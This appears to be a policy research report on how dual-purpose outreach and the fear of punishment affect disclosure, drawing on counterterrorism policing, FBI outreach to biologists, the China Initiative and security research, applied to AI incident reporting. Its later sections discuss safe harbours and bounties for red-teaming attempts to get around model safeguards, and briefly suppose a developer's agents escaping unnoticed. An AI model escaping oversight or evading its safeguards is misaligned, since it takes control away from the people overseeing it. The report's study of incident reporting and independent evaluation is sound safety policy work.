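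Among people who did not consider terrorism a serious risk, those who thought the police searched and monitored their community more often were less cooperative and had less confidence in the police. There was no significant link among people who did consider it serious. Perceived fairness mattered in both groups. An AI developer that takes catastrophic risk seriously might similarly tolerate more scrutiny than one that thinks officials are exaggerating, though it would still object to unfair treatment.

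The evidence that fairness increases cooperation is weaker than these results suggest. The survey measured attitudes only once, so people who already liked the police could have rated them as fair and offered to help for that same reason. General attitudes to authority predicted cooperation about as well as fairness did. All the factors together explained only about a fifth of the variation, and the survey measured intended rather than actual cooperation. Just under half of eligible people took part, and those most afraid of surveillance may have been the least willing to discuss terrorism with a stranger on the telephone.

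*Mechanisms for Eliciting Cooperation in Counterterrorism Policing* (Huq, Tyler and Schulhofer, 2011) repeated the New York survey with 300 Muslims in London in early 2010. Fair treatment again predicted cooperation better than views of the threat or of police effectiveness did. The London survey has the same weaknesses, but finding the same pattern in a second city makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to New York.

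### FBI outreach and intelligence files

The New Yorkers were describing suspicions, but documents that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published in December 2011 confirmed that some of the FBI's community outreach had also served intelligence purposes. In 2007, agents in San Jose attended a mosque outreach meeting with 50 people from 27 Muslim community and religious organisations. They wrote a memo naming each participant and sent it to three case files. In 2009, an agent doing outreach at a university in Chico, California, talked to a student about the Saudi Student Association, and a memo containing the student's address and social security number went to Washington.

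From 2006, FBI field offices had to state in their outreach reports whether the work had helped investigations or built up intelligence. In 2008 its intelligence directorate created its own community outreach files.

Further documents released in March 2012 covered a separate "mosque outreach" programme that the FBI's San Francisco office ran from 2004 until at least 2008. Agents visited one mosque in Seaside five times in 2005 and took notes on conversations about flight delays, the purchase of a new building and a sale of dates after prayers. According to the ACLU, they marked these notes as "positive intelligence" and shared them outside the FBI. The documents do not indicate that agents told the people they met how the FBI would use the conversations.

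The ACLU argues that this destroyed the trust that outreach was supposed to create. That is plausible, but the files record only what agents did, not how people reacted. Michael German, then at the ACLU, told Democracy Now! that the mosque outreach records came only from San Francisco. The New York survey doesn't measure the reaction either, because it took place more than two years before the documents came out. It found that people who suspected surveillance still said they would help, but proof that a particular dinner guest had been taking notes might have affected them differently.

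### Prevent in Britain

Prevent is the part of Britain's counter-terrorism strategy meant to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Teachers, doctors, relatives and others can refer someone they are worried about, and the authorities may offer that person support. Prevent has operated alongside neighbourhood policing since 2007, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Reflecting on the United Kingdom “Prevent” Counterterrorism Strategy*. The officers who build local relationships may therefore also be looking for signs of extremism. Critics have long accused Prevent of spying on Muslims, while officials describe it as a way to protect vulnerable people.

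Police forces tend to argue that the two roles are compatible. *Policing with Muslim Communities in the Age of Terrorism*, in Police Chief Magazine, describes the Los Angeles Police Department's approach of increasing outreach because of the terrorist threat. *Community Based Counterterrorism Policing* (Lambert and Parsons, 2016), which draws on experience in London, is more cautious. It describes tensions between everyday policing and work that protects the state, and between the police and the government of the day, and recommends reconciling them where feasible.

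Studies of the public have found less damage than Prevent's critics might expect. *Listening to British Muslims* (2020), by the consultancy Crest Advisory, found that most British Muslims would refer someone they feared was at risk of radicalisation, much like the rest of the public. But many had never heard of Prevent, so its reputation couldn't have deterred them. The result is therefore stronger evidence that British Muslims want to prevent terrorism than that Prevent's second purpose is harmless.

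For *Community Reporting Thresholds* (2017), Thomas, Grossman and colleagues interviewed people in Britain about reporting someone close to them. Many were willing to report, mainly out of concern for the person, but worried about what would happen to that person afterwards. They generally preferred to talk face to face with somebody local rather than call a national counter-terrorism hotline. Like the New York survey, both British studies recorded what people said they would do.

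### Fear, betrayal and unfair treatment

People could withhold information because they fear the consequences, feel betrayed, or think the authority treats them unfairly. These reasons are hard to tell apart in practice, but the studies support different ones.

Fear of deportation best explains the changes in crime reporting. Reports rose when the Dallas programme lowered the risk of deportation. Jácome also cites a study by Comino and colleagues, which estimated that gaining legal status under the 1986 amnesty raised the share of crimes that unauthorised immigrants reported by about 20 percentage points. Fear would explain why this effect was much larger, since legal status removed most of the danger while the Dallas programme only reduced it. The explanation fits less well with the finding that reporting rose about as much in neighbourhoods with few noncitizens as in those with many. Jácome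 points out that people in neighbourhoods with many noncitizens might also have wanted to keep the police away from their neighbours, which could have offset the effect of their own greater relief.

Betrayal explains the response in Pakistan better than fear of punishment does, since few parents had reason to think a vaccinator's report would get them arrested. Beyond any resentment, many seem to have concluded that people who had lied about the purpose of a campaign might also be lying about the vaccine. The vaccine in the CIA's campaign was apparently genuine, but parents had no easy way to check. AI developers can judge a request for information more easily than parents could judge a vaccine, but they can rarely find out where a report goes after they send it.

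The case for fair treatment is the least certain because it rests on surveys. It is also the easiest for an authority to act on, since officials who can't promise immunity can still explain their decisions, apply rules consistently and consult the people affected.

### Did secrecy make the harm worse?

A second purpose can do harm even when it is disclosed. American police departments did not hide their cooperation with immigration authorities, and Hispanic victims still reported fewer crimes. Distrust can also spread to other services despite such openness. Jácome cites Alsan and Yang's finding that Secure Communities reduced Hispanic citizen households' use of food stamps by 10 per cent and of a federal disability and old-age benefit by 30 per cent. Neither benefit involved the police. The citizens could not be deported themselves, but they were probably afraid for relatives, as many people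 in the census experiments seem to have been.

Investigators find secrecy attractive because people have no reason to hold back while the second purpose stays hidden. The harm comes if the secret gets out, and much of it may fall on others. In Pakistan, it fell on ordinary vaccinators and on children whose parents had never met Afridi's team. The CIA did not have to consider this harm when it planned the operation.

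When people know that outreach has a second purpose, they can decide what is safe to share. They may withhold one kind of information and continue to give others, as Dallas residents seem to have done by reporting assaults more readily than thefts. After a deception, people can't be sure which other promises are false, so they may withdraw more broadly. A hidden purpose would therefore reduce cooperation in other areas more than an open one would, but the studies can't confirm this. The Pakistani and American cases differ in the service, the danger and the presence of a group like the Taliban that was eager to exploit the scandal, and no study here compared the same outreach with its second purpose disclosed to some people and hidden from others.

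### How far this applies to AI companies

The laws in California and New York specify who may receive an incident report, so the second purpose of reporting is disclosed. In that respect, a developer is more like a crime victim in Dallas than a parent in Pakistan. A voluntary federal channel that passed near-miss reports to prosecutors without telling developers would be more like the FBI's mosque outreach. If developers found out, they might become wary of other safety bodies too.

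AI companies, however, have far more bargaining power than any mosque congregation had. A company's lawyers can ask who will see a report and negotiate written terms before the company hands anything over, as OpenAI did with METR.

Executives also have less to fear personally, since a fine or an injunction can be expensive but doesn't separate a family. Companies may therefore react less emotionally than the people in these studies, although they could still disclose less if they calculate that a report would do them more harm than good. They also have less to gain from reporting, because a developer's near-miss report mostly benefits other people, whereas an unauthorised immigrant who reports a burglary might recover stolen property and a parent who accepts a vaccine protects a child.

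Individual engineers resemble the people in these studies more than their employers do. They may have no lawyer of their own and little say over how an interview is used, and some work on visas that depend on their jobs. An engineer who speaks to a safety investigator and later finds the conversation quoted in a lawsuit might stop talking to outside evaluators, even if the company's lawyers had approved the interview and considered its terms clear.

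## Scientists and independent AI researchers: surveys and interviews

Other scientists and programmers are the people most like AI engineers in their work and outlook. American authorities have sought help from several groups of them while investigating some of their colleagues. From about 2009 the FBI courted amateur biologists, and from 2018 the Justice Department prosecuted academics over undisclosed ties to China. Security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's software, have long risked legal action when they report what they find. Plenty of evidence shows how these groups feel, but much less shows what they did.

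### The FBI's outreach to biologists

Many biologists distrusted the FBI in the early 2000s. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Agents needed experts to identify the strain, but they were also questioning people who had experience with anthrax to find the culprit. The FBI and three scientific and university associations (the AAAS, AAU and APLU) later wrote in a joint report that these often contentious meetings had deepened scientists' distrust of law enforcement.

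Two other cases gave scientists more specific reasons for caution. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of the bacterium were missing. The FBI questioned him, and prosecutors brought 69 charges. The jury convicted him on 47, mostly over research contracts unrelated to the vials, and he went to prison for two years. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, called emergency services because his wife had died. The responders noticed the laboratory equipment he used in his art, and federal agents in protective suits searched the house. Kurtz spent four years fighting fraud charges over how he had obtained harmless bacteria before a judge dismissed the case.

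The FBI set up a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate in 2006 and placed a coordinator in each of its 56 field offices. According to *Hands-On Introduction to Synthetic Biology for Security Professionals* (Adames, Gallegos and colleagues, 2019), the coordinators' duties include building partnerships with companies, universities and amateur biologists, who do genetic experiments as a hobby at home or in shared laboratories. The outreach to amateurs began with an event in San Francisco in August 2009, according to *FBI, AAAS Collaborate on Ambitious Outreach to Biotech Researchers and DIY Biologists* (Lempinen, 2011). *The FBI and biohackers* (Wolinsky, 2016) describes a booth and a workshop that the FBI ran the same year at iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering. The FBI later sponsored the competition and held conferences for amateurs.

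Edward You, the agent who organised much of this work, said in an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, that he wanted a "network of sentinels". Scientists would tell their local coordinator about suspicious orders, odd enquiries about their research or a colleague who seemed to be turning to extremism. In return, the scientists would know an agent who already understood their work, which might spare them a search like the one at Kurtz's house.

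In June 2012 the FBI flew nearly 60 people from several continents to a three-day meeting in Walnut Creek, California. Agents kept telling them that they worked for the "new FBI", not the old one, according to Scroggins, in *DIYbio and the "New FBI"*. Three German journalists who had taken up biohacking described the event in *Becoming biohackers* (Charisius, Friebe and Karberg, 2013). Nathaniel Head, the agent who had organised it, said that the bureau wanted to learn about the field and to tell harmless hobbyists from dangerous ones. In one exercise, an invented amateur called Deb sneaked castor beans, the source of the poison ricin, into a shared laboratory and had angry political arguments with other members. The FBI advised reporting her. When somebody asked, Head said that the bureau had never come across a real person like Deb.

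The outreach was openly dual-purpose, since the agents who offered help with safety also investigated crimes. But they mainly asked people to report suspicious behaviour by others, which is easier than asking an AI developer to file an incident report about its own failure.

### Welcome in America, wariness in Europe

Many American amateurs welcomed the attention. Genspace, a community laboratory in New York, worked with the FBI from early on, and Charisius and colleagues report that the bureau helped it deal with the city's fire and health authorities. The opening speaker at the Walnut Creek meeting said that such events performed "a vital function", according to a transcript on diyhpl.us. NSABB, a US advisory board on biosecurity, interviewed amateurs and people who knew them for *Strategies to Educate Amateur Biologists and Scientists in Non-life Science Disciplines* (2011). It found that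 amateurs were often happy to meet federal officials in person. But some doubted the security message because they considered their own work harmless and thought the government should worry about hostile states and terrorist groups.

Attendance is a poor measure of trust, because the amateurs had other reasons to attend these meetings. They had little money and no professional association, so an FBI conference was a rare chance to meet one another. Scroggins argues in *A Feral Science?* that the bureau, while trying to contain amateur biology, became one of the main causes of its spread around the world. Cooperation also made the laboratories look respectable at a time when newspapers were speculating about garage bioterrorism.

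An authority can have good relations with an organisation and still see only what the organisation wants it to see. A Californian laboratory that helped host the 2012 meeting gave the FBI a polished presentation on its training courses and safety principles. One of its regular volunteers hardly recognised the laboratory from the presentation and had never heard of most of the courses. During a break, a board member remarked that nobody had cleaned the laboratory before the FBI's visit and that it had run out of bags for biological waste. The laboratory presented itself in much the same way to journalists and company executives, so fear of the FBI was not necessarily the reason.

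European amateurs were more suspicious. Charisius and colleagues hesitated at the hotel door, wondering whether they should tell the FBI what they had been doing for two years. Rüdiger Trojok, a German biohacker, told them that the request to report suspicious activity reminded him of the Stasi, the East German secret police. Most of the visitors from Europe and Asia skipped the day of security exercises, but they seem to have gone sightseeing in San Francisco instead, so their absence is weak evidence of suspicion.

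These Europeans may have objected more to the FBI than to authority in general. The FBI is a foreign police force and could do little to help them with their own regulators. A Danish participant at Walnut Creek said that he could clear up most legal questions by inviting an official for coffee. In Germany, where genetic engineering outside a licensed laboratory is a crime, the amateurs interviewed for *Make your own laboratory* (2025) reported little or no contact with regulators. Several wanted more contact and thought that officials would be more accepting if they saw the work for themselves.

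Some amateur biologists preferred to get safety advice from people outside law enforcement. Jason Bobe, a co-founder of the network DIYbio.org, and Todd Kuiken of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute, launched a website where anyone could ask a biosafety expert a question anonymously and get an answer within about a day. An amateur who had spilled something could ask how to clean it up without giving a name. This made a proper cleanup more likely, but the FBI would not learn what had been spilled or by whom.

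It is hard to tell how much the outreach increased reporting. Edward You told the Combating Terrorism Center that scientists reported potential crimes very quickly, but he gave no numbers. No threats had been identified from amateur laboratories, so they may have had nothing to report. They did tell the FBI where the technology was heading, and scientists more widely had warned it about gene editing. This information was useful, but sharing it exposed nobody to punishment. According to CISAC's *Collaborating on biotech policy*, Megan Palmer, a biosecurity researcher at Stanford, thought the real test would be a "triggering event", such as a suspected attack or an intrusive investigation of biologists. If trust failed then, she expected communication to break down.

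### What American scientists said about the FBI

The FBI helped survey scientists about their attitudes to law enforcement before most of this outreach began. Hafer, Vos and colleagues (2008), in *How Scientists View Law Enforcement*, sent questionnaires to 10,969 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in January and February 2008 and received 1,332 completed surveys, a response rate of about 12 per cent.

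The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Releases Survey Results on the Attitudes of Scientists Toward Law Enforcement* gives the main results. Of those who answered:

- 76 per cent thought that law enforcement officers did not understand their work
- 71 per cent thought that agencies cared more about restricting research for security than about its scientific value
- 63 per cent thought that officers were overzealous about security and interested in censorship
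- 55 per cent thought that officials would restrict the publication of research.

Scientists were inclined to assist with a criminal investigation but reluctant to discuss their own research, and they opposed law enforcement monitoring of research. A request for expert help makes the scientist a consultant, whereas questions about the scientist's own laboratory could be the start of an investigation. An AI company might likewise be willing to advise the FBI on someone else's hacked model but much less willing to discuss its own.

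Scientists preferred an agent to make an appointment or go through an official channel, such as their head of department, and felt most comfortable with someone who knew some science. Michael Stebbins of the Federation said that agents could ease many of the scientists' concerns by explaining what they hoped to achieve. These changes would be easy to make, but going through the head of department could make it harder for an agent to learn about a problem that the head would rather hide.

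The survey's stated margin of error, 2.7 percentage points, covers only random sampling error. It does not account for the 88 per cent who did not respond, and it is hard to guess how their answers would have changed the results. Scientists who most disliked the FBI might have ignored a questionnaire it had helped to write, or they might have responded in order to complain.

Only 15 per cent of respondents, about 200 people, had ever dealt with law enforcement professionally. The Federation concluded that the rest were probably relying on stereotypes, but a biologist who had read about Butler or Kurtz could form a reasonable opinion without meeting an agent. *FBI Invites Academics to Confer on Security* (Aftergood, 2010) quotes a passage saying that scientists' overall views of law enforcement were close to the general public's, although more scientists felt cool towards the FBI.

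The survey came before the amateur outreach, so it cannot show whether the outreach worked. A repeat with the same questions might have shown this, but none seems to have been published. The FBI responded slowly to the complaint that its agents did not understand science. In 2017 it sent 11 employees on a five-day course in Colorado, where they assembled DNA and visited laboratories. Adames and colleagues, who taught the course, write that by the last visit the trainees were pointing out security risks that their hosts had not considered. That skill would help them in investigations as well as in conversations with scientists.

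A separate survey of life scientists was conducted in 2007 for the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Lab Manager's *Survey Samples Life Scientists' Views on Dual Use Research and Bioterrorism* reports that some respondents had ended collaborations, dropped projects or withheld results because they worried about misuse. Many of these decisions came before publication, so a study of published papers would have missed them. The decisions do not show that respondents feared prosecution, because a scientist might drop a dangerous project out of conscience. Respondents were more open to new safeguards if scientists designed and ran them.

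### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. In many of its academic cases, prosecutors charged researchers with fraud or false statements for leaving Chinese posts, grants or other ties off forms submitted to American funding agencies, without accusing them of spying. The agencies collected this information to spot conflicts of interest and double funding, and before 2018 universities had usually handled omissions themselves.

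Evidence at the trial of Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, showed that the FBI agent investigating him had also tried to recruit him as an informant. A judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. The Justice Department dropped or lost several other China Initiative cases against academics and closed the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, said the programme had created a harmful perception of bias, although he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice.

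*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities, conducted from December 2021 to March 2022, as the initiative was ending. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Still, 89 per cent of the scientists said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

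The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group that had campaigned against the initiative, carried out the survey. People who felt threatened by the prosecutions probably had more reason to answer, so the percentages may be too high for Chinese American scientists in general. But the most frightened may have avoided any questionnaire on the subject. There was no earlier survey to compare it with, and hostility to Asian Americans during the pandemic could account for some of the fear.

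There is also some evidence of changed behaviour. Xie and colleagues tracked where scientists worked through the affiliations on their papers, and found a steady increase in scientists of Chinese descent moving from the United States to China. Jia and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of U.S.–China Tensions on U.S. Science*, studied the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities about scientists' foreign ties. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China then became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. Enforcement is probably not the whole explanation, because Chinese universities were also recruiting heavily in these years and China's pandemic restrictions lasted longer than most.

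None of this measures disclosure itself, which could well have increased in one respect. Prosecutors were punishing omissions, so scientists filling in a new form had every reason to list too much. But scientists also feared the activities they had to disclose, such as working with a Chinese laboratory, and feared entering the system at all. A scientist who stops applying for federal grants has fewer forms to fill in, so the government knows less about that person's foreign ties.

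Anybody who had left something off a disclosure form in 2016 could correct it only by admitting to what prosecutors now treated as a crime. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2021 that Justice Department officials were discussing an amnesty for academics who came forward about past foreign funding. Republican politicians objected, and the department did not adopt it. An amnesty might not have been enough anyway, because scientists could lose their jobs without being prosecuted. Science magazine reported in 2023 that the NIH had raised concerns with universities about 246 scientists, and that 103 of them had lost their jobs. Most of them never faced a criminal charge.

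AI developers have a similar problem if they discover that an old public assurance about their safeguards was wrong, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

### Legal threats to security researchers

Security researchers often test products uninvited, so reporting a flaw may require them to reveal how they found it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. A researcher who finds that a website leaks customer records may have read some of them to prove it, and the website's owner may treat the report as an admission of unauthorised access.

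In 2016 a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. Of the 414 researchers who answered its survey, 60 per cent said that the threat of legal action might stop them working with a company to disclose a flaw, but 92 per cent said they generally coordinated their disclosures in some way.

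The two figures are compatible, because the 60 per cent concerns what might put researchers off and the 92 per cent what they usually do. A researcher may work with most companies but avoid one with a reputation for sending lawyers' letters. Campaigners have tended to quote the 60 per cent on its own, as if most researchers kept quiet. The 92 per cent also has limits, since it is self-reported. The working group spread the survey through its members' networks, so there is no meaningful response rate, and the survey would have missed many people who had given up the work because of legal risk.

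Instead of staying silent, researchers who fear legal action from a company can also publish a flaw without warning anyone first or pass it on anonymously. Legal threats may therefore reduce public disclosure less than they reduce private warnings, which give the company time to fix the flaw.

Better evidence of behaviour comes from the US Defense Department. Until November 2016, it had no general channel through which outsiders could lawfully report weaknesses in its websites. It then published a policy that told researchers what they could test and promised not to take legal action against those who followed the rules. By March 2024 it had received 50,000 reports. How much the promise contributed is uncertain, because the department also provided a working inbox, staff to answer the reports and public thanks for the best ones.

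The Justice Department made a broader promise in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for their research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to make that kind of product or its users more secure. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep it quiet.

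The policy binds only federal prosecutors, who could also change it. It does not stop a company from suing, and states have their own computer crime laws. In October 2021 Missouri's governor, Mike Parson, called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had noticed that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers. The reporter had told the state and held the story until officials fixed the problem. Four months later, a county prosecutor declined to bring charges. The federal policy did not exist at the time, but it would not have prevented the threat of state prosecution.

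### Safe harbours for independent AI evaluation

The policy covers AI research less well than conventional security research. Getting a chatbot to give racist advice or explain how to make a weapon may reveal a serious problem, but that problem is not obviously a "security flaw" in a computer. Independent evaluators also face the more ordinary risk that the company will close their accounts. Most developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but evaluators have to make such attempts to test whether the safeguards work.

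*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Developers cannot easily tell a researcher from a malicious user who types the same prompts, so the paper suggested letting trusted third parties, such as universities, vouch for people in advance, or offering a fair and transparent appeal to people whose accounts had been closed.

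More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The signatures show that concern was common among people who follow the issue, but they do not measure how many evaluations companies' terms had prevented. The paper's evidence of harm consists mostly of examples, such as that of the artist Reid Southen, who lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it would reproduce frames from well-known films. Southen published the findings anyway, so this is an example of retaliation rather than a chilling effect. Nobody has counted how many people, if any, decided against similar work after seeing what happened to Southen.

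Evaluators also say they worry about favouritism. Developers have given selected outsiders special access, and a researcher who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften criticism. METR's reviewers acknowledged a similar pressure when they wrote about their work at OpenAI. A safe harbour open to anyone who follows published rules would make evaluators depend less on invitations, although they would see much less than METR did.

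In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues turned to what happens after someone finds a problem. They recommended that:

- evaluators use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct
- developers run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and give legal protection to those who use them
- somebody builds a shared system for sending a report to everyone it affects.

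The last recommendation matters because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on its competitors' models too, so an evaluator who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. But each extra recipient might object to how the evaluator found the flaw, so wide circulation makes sense only if most recipients have made the same promise as the first developer.

### What companies and governments have adopted

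After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its existing promise to security researchers to cover academic research on model safety, though it remained unclear exactly what the promise protected. Several developers have since opened reward programmes for people who defeat their models' safeguards, but these can come with conditions. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a general method of getting dangerous biological information out of one of its products, it chose the participants and made them sign confidentiality agreements. Under such terms, the company learns about the flaw, but the public and other developers may not.

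In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. A standard text saves researchers from interpreting a different promise from every company, but it protects them only from organisations that adopt it.

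The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes furthest. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure policy and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. However, each company decides which evaluators are suitable, and Meta refused to sign the code.

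American law has changed less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on AI bias and similar harms from the ban on bypassing digital locks, even though the Justice Department had written in support of protecting such research. The Office concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms of service and account closures, which an exemption would not change. If it was right, the companies could remove most of these difficulties without waiting for Congress.

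All of these measures protect outsiders from the company they are evaluating, but leave the company exposed to the consequences of what they find. This may be one reason companies have found it easier to offer rewards under confidentiality agreements than to offer open access. These measures are separate from safe harbours for companies that report their own incidents.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these promises led to more testing or more reports. A developer could do so fairly easily by comparing the number and seriousness of outsiders' reports before and after it changed its terms, and making the same comparison for a developer that kept its terms. It would have to account for new models and for the growing number of people who test them.

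### Staff inside AI companies

There is least evidence about the people who see incidents first. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a broad sample of AI company staff or evaluators whether they would describe an incident to an authority that could act against their employer. Such a survey would be difficult to do well because many staff have signed confidentiality agreements, their employers could discourage them from answering, and an engineer who is afraid to talk to a regulator may be just as afraid to talk to a researcher.

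The June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is limited evidence of how staff behaved. Its 13 signatories had all worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and they asked companies to let staff raise safety concerns with the public and regulators without retaliation. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names, as did two of its former employees, although the letter described no specific incident and accused nobody of a crime.

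## Designs that separate learning from punishment

Six signatories of the 2024 letter withheld their names, but a company that reports an incident can rarely stay anonymous, because so few companies train the largest models. It needs another reason to trust that a report made for safety will not become evidence against it. Older industries have tried to provide one, either by sending reports to a body that cannot punish or by limiting how officials and courts may use them.

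### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries with established reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They drew up seven features from earlier research and sorted examples from each industry by those features. The table shows the choice each goal tends to favour, although many real systems don't fit this pattern neatly.

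| Feature | If the goal is learning | If the goal is accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent a repeat | Hold someone responsible |
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff or companies, to a body that does not regulate them | Companies or the public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident (safety, rights or security) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| How far the risk developed | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
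| Voluntary or mandatory | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Often nobody outside the system | Usually the regulator, if a company reports |
| What happens next | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits or regulatory action |

Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and punishment, because the two goals often call for opposite choices. Many companies will not voluntarily report to a regulator that may fine them for what they disclose. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another through which the public can report problems and prompt an audit.

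The comparison uses deliberately chosen examples and does not measure how much people disclosed under each design. Combined systems might be rare for other reasons, such as agencies copying each other. Denmark's aviation law also suggests that one authority can both receive reports and enforce rules if the law restricts how it uses the reports.

Still, a recipient that doesn't regulate has another advantage. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, whereas a body like NASA has less of its reputation at stake.

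Sending reports to an independent recipient does not ensure participation. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation reporting system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Railroads vary greatly in size, so the companies that joined may have employed a much larger share of the workforce than 23 in 800. Pilots can report to NASA without asking their airline, but railroad workers could use their system only if their employer had joined. A system for AI engineers that required their employers' consent would have the same weakness.

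Reporting can be nearly complete when people have little to fear. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that American aviation's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Nobody is likely to lose a licence over such a collision, although the reporting rate may also be high because a damaged engine is hard to hide.

Fear of lawsuits can discourage reporting even if the recipient has no power to punish. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if litigants could not obtain the reports. The survey measured stated intentions, though, and the question itself may have suggested the answer. Wei and Heim also cite research finding that companies that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. They have some reason to do so, since in 2020 a federal court ordered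 the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had helped commission the report. Another company might respond by asking its consultants for an oral briefing instead of a written report.

### Use restrictions in cybersecurity law

Two American laws limit how officials may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers voluntary sharing, and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) makes some reports compulsory.

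Under the 2015 Act, companies can give the government and each other "cyber threat indicators", which are technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server. The Act bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using indicators shared with the federal government to regulate a company's "lawful activities". Limiting the protection to lawful activities leaves a large gap, because a company that fears enforcement usually worries that it did something unlawful. State and local governments may also use the indicators for listed law-enforcement purposes.

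The Act's record of encouraging companies to share threat data is weak evidence that similar protection would make developers report their own failures. A developer that explains how its agents escaped, and why nobody noticed, reveals far more about its own mistakes than a company that shares the address of an attacker's server. Much of the developer's explanation also probably wouldn't count as an indicator under the Act.

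The 2015 Act is also unreliable because Congress has let it lapse twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). It now expires on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has held up a long renewal while he seeks changes to protect free speech.

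If the Act expires, information that companies have already shared stays protected, but it becomes difficult to plan a longer-term system based on the Act. Industry groups told House leaders in July that another lapse would endanger the Treasury Department's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, through which companies and agencies find and patch software flaws in response to AI.

#### The 2022 Act

CIRCIA will require companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take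 effect in early 2027, so nobody yet knows how well CIRCIA's protections work.

The Act gives companies a reason to report early by making protection weaker the longer they hold out:

1. If a company reports, governments may not regulate it or take enforcement action against it using information they obtained solely from the report. Litigants cannot obtain the report or use it in court.
2. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask for information. GovInfo's text of the Act gives the company's answer the same protection as a report.
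3. If the company does not answer adequately, CISA can issue a subpoena. It may then pass what it learns to the attorney general or a regulator for possible prosecution or enforcement.

Step 2 gives a company that missed the 72-hour deadline a second chance at protection. Without it, the company would have no legal reason to come forward on the fourth day.

The protection in step 1 has several gaps. Because of the word "solely", an agency can act on the same facts if it also finds them in a newspaper or a victim's complaint. According to the text on GovInfo, the restriction on regulators doesn't apply if an agency has expressly let companies meet its reporting rules by filing with CISA. CISA must also make each report available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, so a company has to trust them all to respect the restriction.

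The Act restricts private plaintiffs less. According to the text on GovInfo, it bars lawsuits based solely on a company's submission of a report, so customers can still sue a company for losing their data. Like Representative Moran's AI bill, the Act also protects only documents that a company creates for the "sole purpose" of reporting.

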